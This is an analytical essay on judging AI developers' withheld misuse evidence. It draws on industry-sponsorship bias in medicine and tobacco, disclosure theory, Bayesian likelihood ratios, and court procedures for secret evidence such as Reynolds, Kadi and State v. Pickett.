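In September Sacks also suggested a fair test of sincerity. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the companies to slow down voluntarily if they wished, and said that product liability should discipline AI instead of a system of government approval. Anthropic has since slowed down a little. Amodei wrote in November that the company had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Six weeks is not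 long, though, and outsiders cannot tell what else might have caused the delay. Talking about danger also hurts the companies politically. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) describes the AI leaders as a growing liability in the eyes of lawmakers and the White House.

The cyber findings give some idea of how much a company with these interests exaggerates. Nearly all the flaws that outside firms checked for Anthropic were real, but by May only 62% of the "high" and "critical" ratings had held up. Anthropic overstated the severity of its findings, but by much less than a charge of fearmongering implies.

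### When an admission counts as evidence

People rarely invent facts that damage them, so an admission usually deserves more belief than a boast. This applies only if the admission really harms the speaker and the speaker does not expect a larger gain from it. The speaker must also have been able to keep quiet, since a company that expects a leak loses little by confessing first.

Anthropic's disclosure that its biological filters had not covered its contract workers meets these conditions fairly well, since it embarrassed the company and outsiders could not easily have discovered the gap. The restricted release of Mythos Preview is a less clear case. Anthropic gave up sales, but it also gained a lot of publicity and the gratitude of the 50 or so organisations it gave access to.

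Many statements mix an admission with a reassurance, and the admission does not make the reassurance more credible. Anthropic's disclosure is strong evidence that the filters were off. Anthropic also judged that the risk stayed low, but a company would want readers to believe that, so the judgement needs separate support.

### How far sponsors have bent results elsewhere

Nobody has yet measured how much AI companies' interests distort their reports on misuse, though researchers have measured this effect in medicine and other fields for decades.

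#### Drugs and medical devices

In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, pooled 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 studies with other funding found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51).

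The Cochrane reviewers could not explain the gap by poor methods. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the standard checks for bias, and did better at blinding, which means hiding who received the real treatment. A checklist such as STREAM could miss the same kind of bias, since a company can choose the test, comparison or wording that suits it. The reviewers also found that conclusions agreed with results only 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in others. A reader of a model report should therefore give more weight to the scores than to the developer's summary of them.

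The medical evidence applies imperfectly to AI because Cochrane's well-supported finding is about efficacy, meaning whether a product does what its maker sells it to do. On harms, Cochrane had only four papers, and the ratio of 1.37 could plausibly have been anything from 0.64 to 2.93. Claims that a model is brilliant at biology resemble efficacy claims, while claims that it is safe resemble claims about harms, so the medical evidence gives better grounds for expecting companies to overstate ability than to understate danger.

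#### Antidepressants

Drug companies seeking approval in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all their main trials, including the failures. Researchers can therefore compare what the regulator saw with what doctors could read. *Reporting bias in medical research* summarises the best-known comparison, which covered 74 trials of older antidepressants.

| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Journal article reads as positive | Journal article reads as not positive | Unpublished |
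|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared to have succeeded, but the FDA's figure was 51%. The drugs' average effect also looked 32% larger than it was.

The table also shows how strong the evidence from a published success was. Of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive, 37 (97%) appeared as positive articles, compared with 11 of the 36 (31%) that it did not. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.2, which is useful evidence but much weaker than a reader would expect from a well-run trial in a good journal.

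Reporting has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, made the same comparison for four newer drugs. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%), compared with 11% of the older negative trials by the same team's count. Inflation of the average effect halved, from 0.10 to 0.05 on a standard scale. Vilazodone still followed the old pattern, with both of its positive trials published in journals and none of its five negative ones.

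In the time between the two groups of trials, medical journals and then Congress began requiring companies to register trials and report the results. Turner and colleagues could not prove that these rules caused the improvement, and the newer trials were also about three times larger. The comparison was possible only because the FDA had a complete list of the trials.

AI developers do not file a list of their tests, so a reader of a model report cannot tell how many results are missing. McCaslin and colleagues describe how a company could report selectively, for example by giving only results from a model with its safeguards on. This would make the model look less dangerous than it would be once someone bypassed the safeguards. On general ability tests, companies have tried several versions of a model to get a good score and compared their models with rivals' outdated scores. McCaslin and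 colleagues worry that similar practices could spread to safety tests.

#### Tamiflu

From 2002, governments spent billions of dollars stockpiling the flu drugs Tamiflu and Relenza, believing they would keep people out of hospital during a pandemic, though there was little public evidence for this. *Reporting bias in medical research* records that only two of ten company trials of Tamiflu had been published, and that its maker, Roche, at first declined to share the rest.

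A team working with Cochrane eventually obtained the full internal reports of 20 Tamiflu trials and 26 Relenza trials, and spent several years reviewing more than 160,000 pages of regulatory documents. Cochrane's *Tamiflu and Relenza* (2014) reports that the drugs shortened symptoms by about half a day, with little evidence that they reduced hospital admissions or cases of confirmed pneumonia. For Tamiflu in adults, I.M. Matters' *Review of anti-flu drugs find little benefit* (2014) puts the reduction in symptom time at 16.8 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.4 to 25.1 hours.

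*Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* describes a later reanalysis of oseltamivir (sold as Tamiflu), funded by Roche, which found a gain of about a day among people with laboratory-confirmed flu who started treatment within 48 hours. It differs from the earlier analysis mainly in which patients it counts, and a doctor could reasonably prefer either. Hanula, Bortolussi-Courval and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, pooled 15 trials with 6,166 patients and again found no reduction in hospital admissions, though they could not settle the question for people at high risk.

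Tamiflu is the closest of these cases to withheld misuse evidence, because governments made an expensive decision using Roche's account of trials they could not read in full. Roche's finding was exaggerated, though the drug does have some effect. But Roche had no safety reason for secrecy, so outsiders could press it until it released the full reports. A developer whose evidence would be dangerous to publish can refuse indefinitely, so an exaggerated finding might never be corrected.

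#### Passive smoking and sweeteners

The most extreme figures come from tobacco. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* describes a study of 106 review articles on passive smoking from 1980 to 1995. People with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 29 of the 39 reviews that found no harm. Of the industry-linked reviews, 94% found no harm, compared with about 13% of the rest. The news item's headline figure, that industry-linked authors were 88 times more likely to find no harm, is an odds ratio; the percentages differ by a factor of about seven. Three quarters of the 106 articles did not disclose their funding.

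Few AI claims deserve that much suspicion. The tobacco companies were defending their main product against a finding that could have ruined them, and they had picked writers who would help. Unlike the tobacco companies, the large AI developers publish warnings about their own products. The tobacco figures are a better guide to what might happen if a misuse finding threatened to take a company's best model off the market.

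Financial interests can also bias findings towards alarm. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* examined reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Authors with financial ties to the food industry reached favourable conclusions in 18 of 22 reviews, compared with 4 of 9 for authors without ties. Competing industries had paid for all four of the unfavourable reviews by authors with ties. Readers should discount an AI company's frightening findings about a rival's model for the same reason they discount its comforting findings about its own.

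### What silence shows

A developer may also say nothing about a test that readers would expect it to have run. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed an economic theory of this kind of silence in 1981.

Suppose ten restaurants have hygiene scores from 1 to 10. Each may post its true score in the window or post nothing, but none can post a false score. The restaurant with a 10 will post it. Customers then know that a silent restaurant scored 9 at best, and will guess about 5. The restaurant with a 9 would rather post its score than have people think it a 5, so it posts too. The same reasoning applies to the 8, the 7 and so on, so every restaurant except the worst has a reason to post. In theory, if a firm could prove good news but stays silent, its news must be bad.

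*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model costs less over its lifetime. A sensible customer would ask which comparisons he left out.

People are less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested the theory in a laboratory with 324 people. One player privately received a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it, and the other then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second when it was more accurate. About 95% of players with a 4 or 5 revealed it. Most of those with a 2 stayed silent, which was the better choice because the guessers guessed too high.

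In Jin and colleagues' experiment, players guessed numbers that other players could choose to hide. Over 45 rounds, the guessers learned to distrust silence only when they swapped roles and found out the true number after every round. General statistics about how often people hid their numbers were not enough. Readers of model reports almost never learn what a developer withheld, so the result suggests that most readers will be too trusting.

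#### When the firm has an excuse

The theory assumes that publishing good news does a firm little harm and that everyone knows the firm has news. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price without helping a competitor. If investors cannot be sure that a silent manager knows anything, they cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

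An information hazard also gives a developer cover for withholding a bad result. If a model fails at one obscure step in making a pathogen, the result is reassuring, but a full account would tell an attacker which step to get help with elsewhere. Readers who see no account of the test cannot tell this developer from one whose model succeeded.

Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose 30% of a company's test results are alarming and it hides all of those. If it can safely publish every reassuring result, and does, then silence means that the result was alarming. Now suppose that 40% of the reassuring results are also too hazardous to publish. Of every 100 tests, 30 are alarming and hidden, and 28 of the 70 reassuring ones are hidden too. Silence now means alarm in 30 cases out of 58, or 52%. Other shares give other answers:

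| Reassuring results that the company cannot publish | Chance that silence hides an alarming result |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 40% | 52% |
| 80% | 35% |
| All | 30% |

In the last row silence is uninformative, and the reader is back at the 30% they started with.

This excuse applies only to publication. A developer that cannot publish a reassuring result can usually still show it to the UK AI Security Institute or another trusted evaluator and ask for a statement. If it could easily do this and does not, far fewer innocent explanations remain, and the reader should move up the table towards 81%. A company might reply that reviews take time and evaluators have few staff, which is a good reason for a missing statement in the week before a release but a poor one a year later.

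The antidepressant trials fit the top of the table. The companies had no safety reason to hide a failed trial, and 22 of the 23 trials that were not published in a journal had negative or questionable results.

A developer's silence about a test can be reassuring if the developer tends to publish alarming results. Suppose 30 of every 100 tests produce alarming results, and the developer publishes 80% of those, because it wants to look responsible or powerful, but only half of the reassuring ones, because they are dull. Then 6 alarming and 35 reassuring results go unpublished, so an unpublished result is alarming only about 15% of the time. Readers therefore need to work out which results a developer tends to publish before they can interpret its silence.

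Jin and colleagues mention other reasons for silence, drawn from earlier research. A seller may avoid testing a product so that nobody can ask for the results. A firm may also withhold good news because customers would notice when the good news stopped. Anthropic faced the second problem in September 2026, when it could reassure readers about the biological abilities of its 2025 models but no longer about those of its current ones. A company that had never given the assurance could have avoided the question.

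### Working out how much to believe

When a developer does report a finding, Bayes' rule gives a way to combine the report with what the reader already thought. It is easiest to use with odds. A 20% chance means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The rule is

odds after the report = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio, as before, is the chance of the report if the claim is true divided by its chance if the claim is false. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves.

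Suppose a developer announces that secret tests show its new model can get a trained biologist past a serious obstacle to making a weapon. From public evidence, the reader had thought this claim 20% likely to be true. They guess that the developer would report a true finding with probability 0.7, since it might miss the problem or keep quiet. They guess that it would report a false one with probability 0.2, because of a bad test, too much caution or a wish to look powerful. The likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.875, or a probability of 47%.

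An outside tester then confirms the finding. If the tester ran its own tests, the reader might think it would confirm a true finding with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2. The likelihood ratio is then 4, which raises the odds that the finding is true to 3.5 to 1, a probability of 78%.

If the tester mostly read the developer's data, a mistake in the data would probably mislead the tester too, who might then confirm a false finding with probability 0.6. The ratio falls to 1.33, and the odds rise only to 1.17 and the probability to 54%, even though the tester may be just as honest and skilled as before. The six earlier questions about an evaluator's access and terms help a reader decide which ratio is closer to the truth.

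These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any AI company. Readers who begin with different beliefs will end in different places:

| Belief before | After the developer's report | After an independent test as well | After a review of the developer's data instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 42% | 20% |
| 20% | 47% | 78% | 54% |
| 50% | 78% | 93% | 82% |

A reader who initially put the risk at 5% and one who put it at 50% can both accept the same report as evidence and still disagree widely. Their disagreement is about the public evidence behind their initial estimates, which they can discuss without access to confidential material.

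Readers can better judge a developer's score if they know whether anyone outside the company has reproduced it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes marking a score as "first-party-only" when every report of it comes from the model's developer. Readers who saw this label would know to stop at the second column of the table. But the label depends on who reported the score, so another organisation could remove it by repeating the developer's figure without running the test. The label would seldom matter for some subjects, such as social impacts. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) counted 248 sources that evaluated models' social impacts after release, and 211 of them came entirely from outsiders. The label would matter more for secret misuse tests, because their results come mostly from developers.

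#### Where the inputs might come from

The starting belief should come from public tests like those described earlier, such as Active Site's laboratory trial for claims about novices. The false-report rate is harder to estimate. The antidepressant trials offer a rough guide, since their ratio of 3.2 is close to the 3.5 used here. But that ratio describes companies reporting what they wanted doctors to believe.

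A developer's record can replace part of the calculation. The 62% figure for Mythos Preview's severity ratings is the share of alarms that proved right, so it does not imply a false-report rate of 38%. It already combines the likelihood ratio with how common serious flaws were among the candidates, so a reader can start at about 62% for another flaw of the same sort.

The wording of a report also changes the likelihood ratio. A company might well say of almost any strong model that it "could not rule out" danger. If the probability of that statement is 0.9 when the model is dangerous and 0.7 when it is not, the ratio is about 1.3, and a reader who thought danger 20% likely moves only to 24%. A damaging admission can be much stronger evidence, even if companies seldom make one. If a developer would admit a failure with probability 0.3 when it had happened and 0.02 when it had not, the ratio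 is 15, and a reader's belief that it happened rises from 20% to 79%.

#### A limit on what unseen evidence can prove

The secret tests might make anyone who saw them 99.9% sure of the claim, but the reader has only the developer's report. The strength of that report as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the report if the claim is true divided by the chance of the report if the claim is false (the false-report rate). Since the first chance cannot be more than 1, the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the false-report rate. With a false-report rate of 0.2, it is at most 5, however good the hidden evidence is.

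| False-report rate | Largest possible ratio | Highest belief a reader at 20% can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 56% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 83% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 96% |

For one report to raise a reader's belief from 20% to 95%, the report would have to be 76 times as likely if the finding were true as if it were false. That requires a false-report rate of about 1.3% or less. A rate that low would be hard to defend for any company with money at stake, given how often honest researchers get difficult experiments wrong. A developer that says its hidden evidence is overwhelming may be right, but saying so more forcefully does not raise the limit on how far readers should believe it.

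Independent confirmation raises the limit on how far reports can shift a reader's belief. If two testers would each have a 0.2 probability of reporting a finding when it is false, and their errors are independent, their reports together can multiply the odds that the finding is true by at most 25, compared with 5 for one report. A reader who starts at 20% could then reach 86%. If the second tester always repeats the first one's mistakes, the limit stays at 5.

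A similar limit applies to reassurance. Suppose the same developer always announces either danger or safety. It would then call a dangerous model safe with probability 0.3 and a harmless one safe with probability 0.8. The likelihood ratio is 0.375, so a reader who had put the chance of danger at 20% would lower it to about 9% after an announcement of safety. Even if the developer never raised a false alarm, the estimate would fall only to about 7%, because the developer would still miss or hide the danger in three out of ten dangerous models. Whoever decides about the model has to judge whether 7% is low enough, given how bad the harm would be.

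## Weighing withheld evidence in court

Sometimes a judge has to decide whether 7% is low enough. A scientist who cannot check a finding can leave the question open, but a court has to rule by a certain date. If the evidence does not settle the question, the burden of proof determines the outcome. In an ordinary civil case, a party has to show that its claim is more likely true than not, and it loses if the judge or jury remains undecided. In the earlier example, a developer's report raised the reader's estimate from 20% to 47%, so that reader would have to find the claim unproved.

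A court also has to be fair to the side that cannot see the evidence. That side has the strongest motive to find mistakes in it, and may lose money or liberty because of it. The judge must give reasons that a higher court can check. If the decisive reason is secret, the court may have to write two judgments, one of which the losing party cannot read.

### Five procedures

The table lists several ways courts can handle secret evidence, ordered roughly from most to least disclosure to the other side.

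| Procedure | Who sees the evidence | What the other side learns | Can the court rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective order | The judge, and the other side's lawyers and approved experts | Nearly everything, though the client may not | Yes |
| Unclassified substitute | The judge and the prosecution | A summary, or an admission of facts | Only on the substitute |
| Private inspection | The judge | Whatever the judge releases | Usually only on what the judge releases |
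| Closed material procedure | The judge and a special advocate | A summary of the case, sometimes a thin one | Yes |
| State secrets privilege | Often nobody in the courtroom | Nothing | No |

#### Protective orders

In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial. A company that fears disclosure can ask the judge for a protective order, which limits who may see the material and how. In software disputes, for example, one side's experts often read the other's source code on a computer with no internet connection and may print only a few pages. Some orders let lawyers and outside experts see a document but forbid them to show it to their client.

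Under such an order, an opposing virologist could read a developer's private test questions and tell the court what the questions measured. But few people are qualified to judge such a test, and many of them work for developers, governments or evaluators with a stake in the answer. Punishing a leak would not undo it, so a court would have good reason to order disclosure of everything except hazardous methods.

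#### Unclassified substitutes

Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980, partly to stop defendants from escaping trial by threatening to reveal secrets in court. The defence must say before trial which classified information it plans to use. Prosecutors can then ask to replace a document with an unclassified summary, or with a statement admitting the facts the document would tend to prove. The judge must accept the substitute if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense".

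If the judge rejects the substitute and the Attorney General still forbids disclosure, the judge can dismiss the charges or impose a lesser penalty, such as deciding the disputed point against the government. In 1989 a judge dismissed the Iran-Contra charges against Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief, because the Attorney General would not release material the defence needed.

Substitutes work badly when the judge cannot tell which details matter to the defence. A summary can also leave out the untidy parts of a record, where an opponent would look for mistakes. The Act covers only criminal cases and classified information, so it does not apply to a company's internal tests unless the government has classified them. But a civil judge could borrow the idea of accepting an admission in place of the evidence. A developer that will not reveal how an attacker got past its filters could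 admit, for the purposes of the case, that someone did so on a stated date.

#### Inspection by the judge alone

A judge can read a document privately to decide whether the other side should have it. If the judge accepts the claim of secrecy, the document is normally excluded from the case; otherwise, the other side gets it.

Having the judge review the evidence privately keeps the number of copies small, but the judge hears only from the party that wants secrecy. Most judges could tell whether an accident report mentions secret radar, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a table of virology scores would help an attacker, or whether the test behind the scores was any good. American federal judges can appoint their own expert, though they seldom do.

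#### Closed hearings and special advocates

British courts can sometimes rely on evidence that one party never sees. The model for this procedure is the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, an independent court that hears immigration appeals involving national security. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, reads the withheld evidence and argues for the excluded party in private. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court ruled that judges could not use this procedure in ordinary civil claims without Parliament's permission. Parliament gave that permission in the Justice and Security Act 2013, but only for material whose disclosure would damage national security.

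The leading decision on how much the excluded party must be told is *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), in which the European Court of Human Rights considered the cases of foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without charge. SIAC had upheld their detention, often relying on closed evidence. The court accepted that special advocates could make up for some of the secrecy, but only if each detainee knew enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions. It gave the example of a man accused of attending a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates, who could offer an alibi without knowing who had reported him.

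Nine detainees' complaints reached this stage. Five failed because the government had disclosed detailed allegations, such as meetings with named suspects on particular dates. Four succeeded. Two of those men faced little more than a general claim that they belonged to extremist groups. The other two were accused of raising money for terrorists. They had seen the evidence about the money but not the evidence linking it to terrorism, so they could not answer the central allegation.

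A developer could leave the same gap by publishing a model's high score on a biology test but keeping secret its reasons for thinking the score means the model could help with a weapon. An opponent could then check the score but not challenge the conclusion.

In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)*, the House of Lords applied the Strasbourg ruling to control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and contacts. But in 2011 the UK Supreme Court held that an immigration officer who claimed discrimination after losing his security clearance was not automatically entitled to the same summary. A company in a contract dispute might therefore receive less information than a detainee would.

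The main weakness of the British system is that special advocates cannot contact the excluded party after reading the closed material, except with the court's permission. Nine of the thirteen advocates then serving told a parliamentary committee that this rule caused them serious difficulties. The rule would probably cause more difficulty with technical evidence, since a barrister who did not understand a laboratory result would need the court's permission to ask the excluded party's scientists. A Canadian procedure that partly inspired SIAC let the advocate stay in contact with the excluded party throughout.

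#### The state secrets privilege

The American state secrets privilege goes furthest, since it can remove evidence from a civil case without the judge reading it. Its modern form comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In October 1948 a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment crashed at Waycross, Georgia, after an engine caught fire, and nine people died. The widows of three civilian observers sued and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the surviving crew.

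The Air Force refused, swearing that it could not release the material "without seriously hampering national security". It offered to let the widows' lawyers question the survivors about anything not classified. The trial judge ordered the government to show him the documents, and when it refused, he treated its negligence as proved. An appeal court agreed with him.

The Supreme Court reversed the decision. It held that the head of the department concerned must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. The judge must then decide whether there is a "reasonable danger" of exposing military secrets. If the circumstances alone show such a danger, the judge should not insist on reading the documents, even in private. The more a party needs the evidence, the harder the judge should probe the claim, but no degree of need can defeat the privilege once the judge accepts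 that military secrets are at stake. The Court considered the widows' need weak because they had turned down the chance to question the crew.

The government later declassified the report. According to Inside the Air Force (2003), the families told the Supreme Court that the report contained nothing about the secret equipment and revealed only the Air Force's own fault. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press attributes the errors to the base commander, the mechanics and the crew. Louis Fisher, a constitutional scholar, adds that newspapers had reported on the secret equipment the day after the crash.

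The Supreme Court declined to reopen the case. An appeal court then rejected a claim of fraud in 2005, finding that the family had not shown perjury, according to FindLaw's *Herring v. US* (2005). The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Original 'state secrets' case papers not 'fraud on court'* (2005) reports that the judges thought there was an "obviously reasonable" way to read the Air Force's statements as true. The case shows that a court can infer a "reasonable danger" of secrets from the circumstances and be wrong about what a document contains, though it does not prove that officials lied. Fisher argues, in a book that the Federation of American Scientists describes, that the Court could have sent the report for private inspection, which would have settled the question.

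The privilege can also end a lawsuit entirely. According to EBSCO's *State Secrets Doctrine*, the government has used it to block cases about secret wiretapping and alleged torture. Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, said the CIA had abducted and abused him by mistake, and American courts dismissed his suit. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights found his account proved by other evidence and held Macedonia responsible for its part. A dismissal on these grounds is therefore not evidence that the claim was false.

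Under *Reynolds*, the privilege belongs to the government, and a private party such as an AI company can neither claim nor waive it. No American rule gives companies their own privilege for information hazards. A developer that wants to keep a dangerous result from an opponent therefore normally has to persuade a judge to limit disclosure.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The closest American precedent for an information hazard in court is the government's 1979 attempt to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had pieced the account together, and his editors sent it to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The government asked them to remove the technical parts and sued when they refused.

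In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin had to decide by five o'clock that afternoon, when his temporary order was due to expire. Morland's side said that any diligent reader could find the information in public. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on nuclear weapons, swore for the government that the design was not in the public literature. Warren considered appointing a panel of experts, but decided that it would only add more opinions to those he already had from both sides.

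He concluded that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but that the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in developing one. He also saw a "disparity of risk": a later court could correct the mistake if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but wrongly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war. He offered the parties a panel of five security-cleared mediators, including scientists and journalists, and issued the injunction when mediation did not go ahead.

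This reasoning, though attractive, compares the severity of two possible mistakes but not their likelihood. Judged that way, almost any claim about a weapon of mass destruction would succeed, however weak the evidence. Warren did find that the article could materially shorten some countries' path to a bomb, but he had to base that estimate, the one that most needed close testing, on conflicting affidavits.

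In June the magazine asked the judge to lift the injunction. The government had mistakenly declassified two reports and left them on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years, and both sides agreed that one of them revealed the three key ideas. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin refused. It ruled that a mistaken release did not legally put the reports in the public domain, and it could not tell whether foreign agents had read them. The ruling answered a legal question about official disclosure, but the value of the secrecy depended on whether other countries could already have the information. Other newspapers then published the secret, the government dropped its case, and the article appeared in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

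Among those urging mediation was the Federation of American Scientists, which warned that genetic engineering might one day raise the same conflict.

### Who loses when proof is missing

European judges have been stricter with authorities that cannot support a secret accusation. In October 2001, at the request of the United States, the United Nations put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets. When the European Commission renewed the freeze in 2008, it had only a short UN summary of the allegations.

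In *Commission and Others v Kadi* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union put the burden of proof on the authority, so Kadi did not have to prove his innocence. The authority does not have to produce all its evidence, but it must support at least one reason that would be enough by itself to justify its decision. If the authority cannot produce material that the judges ask for, the judges must decide on the material they have and disregard any reason it does not support.

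An authority cannot use security as a reason to withhold evidence from the judges. The judges decide whether security justifies withholding it from the person concerned. If it does not, and the authority still refuses to disclose the evidence to that person, the judges ignore it. If secrecy is justified, they can use evidence the person has never seen, perhaps after giving a summary, but they must consider whether it deserves less weight because the person could not answer it. Giving it less weight makes sense because an allegation may have an innocent explanation that only the accused could supply.

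One of the five allegations was too vague because it mentioned firms in Albania without naming them or giving dates. The other four were specific enough for Kadi to answer, and he did. But an allegation can be specific without being supported by evidence, and the judges found that none of the four justified the renewal. One concerned a man he had hired in 1992, which might have been enough for the original listing but was too old by 2008 without further evidence.

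The Commission did not have the underlying evidence, so under this rule it could lose a justified measure because another government would not share its files. The rule does at least give the authority a reason to ask for those files, since the authority bears the loss.

### Experts whose data nobody can examine

Evidence about AI misuse would usually reach a court through an expert witness. Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the side calling the expert must show that the testimony is more likely than not to be based on enough facts or data, and on reliable methods reliably applied. The judge decides this before a jury hears the opinion.

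The Supreme Court explained how to judge the reliability of expert testimony in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects. Judges may ask whether the theory can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method goes wrong, what standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. An expert need not satisfy all of these criteria. The Court observed that some ideas are "too particular, too new, or of too limited interest to be published", so a judge need not reject a biological test just because a company has kept it private. But secrecy also makes most of the other questions harder to answer.

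*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) deals with the step from data to conclusion. Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice had received massive doses. The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude their testimony, and said that no judge has to admit an opinion connected to the data only by the "ipse dixit" of the expert, meaning the expert's bare word. An expert who says that a secret score proves a model dangerous or safe, and will not explain why, is asking for the same kind of trust.

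Rule 705, which was designed to simplify testimony, lets such experts state an opinion without first setting out the underlying data, but the other side can demand the data in cross-examination. In federal civil cases, an expert hired to testify must also submit a written report, long before trial, that lists the facts or data the expert considered. A party that fails to supply them often loses the right to use the testimony. A court might accept a protective order in place of full disclosure, but it is unlikely to accept the expert's word alone.

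### Secret software

Courts have already had to decide how far to trust programs whose workings are a trade secret. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court considered TrueAllele, which compares a suspect's DNA with a mixture of several people's DNA and gives a likelihood ratio for the match. Prosecutors wanted to use its result in a murder case. The defence asked to read the source code to challenge the program's reliability, but the maker, Cybergenetics, offered access only on very restrictive terms.

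The appeals court ordered access for the defence to the code and related documents under a protective order. It reasoned that people who write software make mistakes, and that a judge could not properly decide whether this program carried out the science correctly unless the defence had a real chance to examine it. Published validation studies did not make that examination unnecessary, partly because the company's own staff had taken part in many of them.

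Experience with a similar program supports the ruling. In a New York federal case, a defence expert obtained the code of the city's Forensic Statistical Tool and found that it dropped some data from its calculations in a way its users might not have noticed. But courts disagree about whether defendants should get such access. In *People v. Chubbs* (2015), a California appeals court let Cybergenetics keep the TrueAllele code secret because the defendant had not shown why he needed it.

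In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from a secret formula for predicting reoffending at sentencing. It required written warnings about the formula's limits and said the score must not decide the sentence. With these warnings, a judge knows to be careful but can't find an error more easily. A federal judge in Houston took a different approach in 2017, when teachers challenged a secret formula that affected their jobs. He wrote that if decisions based on a secret algorithm deny people a fair process, the remedy is to stop using the algorithm for those decisions, and the company can keep its secret.

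The Houston remedy suits misuse evidence well because a court can be fair without making a dangerous protocol public. It can let the developer withhold the protocol but bar the developer from relying on it. The remedy does not help when the developer is the defendant and its opponent needs the protocol. *Pickett* offers the better model for those cases.

AI models differ from DNA software in that an expert would learn little from a large language model's code or weights about whether it can help make a virus. The expert would need to query the model, preferably the same version that the developer tested, with the same safeguards on or off.

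### AI cases so far

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have weighed withheld evidence of AI misuse, though three American disputes come close. Nagle (2026), in *Just the Docs*, describes a November suit in which four non-profits ask a court to freeze the development of advanced AI at five companies, citing cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. If the suit goes far enough for the sides to exchange documents, the plaintiffs will probably want the companies' unpublished tests.

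Litigants could start with what AI companies have published. Under American evidence rules, a party's own statements are not hearsay when an opponent offers them against it, so a system card that warns of danger could be used as evidence against the company that wrote it. A company that offers its own system card to prove that a model is safe would face a hearsay objection, and would usually need a witness whom the other side could question.

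The suit over the government's secret testing framework concerns access to records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government withheld all 60 pages, including a seven-page framework. The government supplied a Vaughn index, which lists each withheld record and the legal ground for withholding it. The other side can use the index to argue about each document, and a judge who finds the descriptions unconvincing can inspect the documents privately.

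In the third dispute, the government had labelled Anthropic a risk to the national security supply chain. Law360's *Judge Wary Of DOD Excuse For Anthropic Security Risk Label* reports that a California federal judge seemed unconvinced that the label reflected a credible threat rather than retaliation for the company's criticism. The case suggests that judges will look for another motive when someone gives security as the reason for a decision, though it is not about misuse tests.

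### A worked example: the model that never arrived

Suppose a drug company pays $30 million for access to an AI developer's next model. The contract lets the developer withhold the model if it reasonably believes that release would create a serious risk of mass harm. The developer withholds it, citing an unpublished biological test. The drug company sues, alleging the developer's real reason is that it plans to sell its own drug-discovery service.

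The judge would first ask what the developer has to prove. Under this contract, it only has to show that it reasonably believed the model was dangerous, not that the model is dangerous, so much of the relevant evidence is harmless to disclose. The judge can order the developer to hand over the date of the test, the names of those who saw the result, and any emails about the rival service. If the developer decided to withhold the model before the test had finished, its defence would be seriously weakened, and the court could establish this without seeing the biological evidence.

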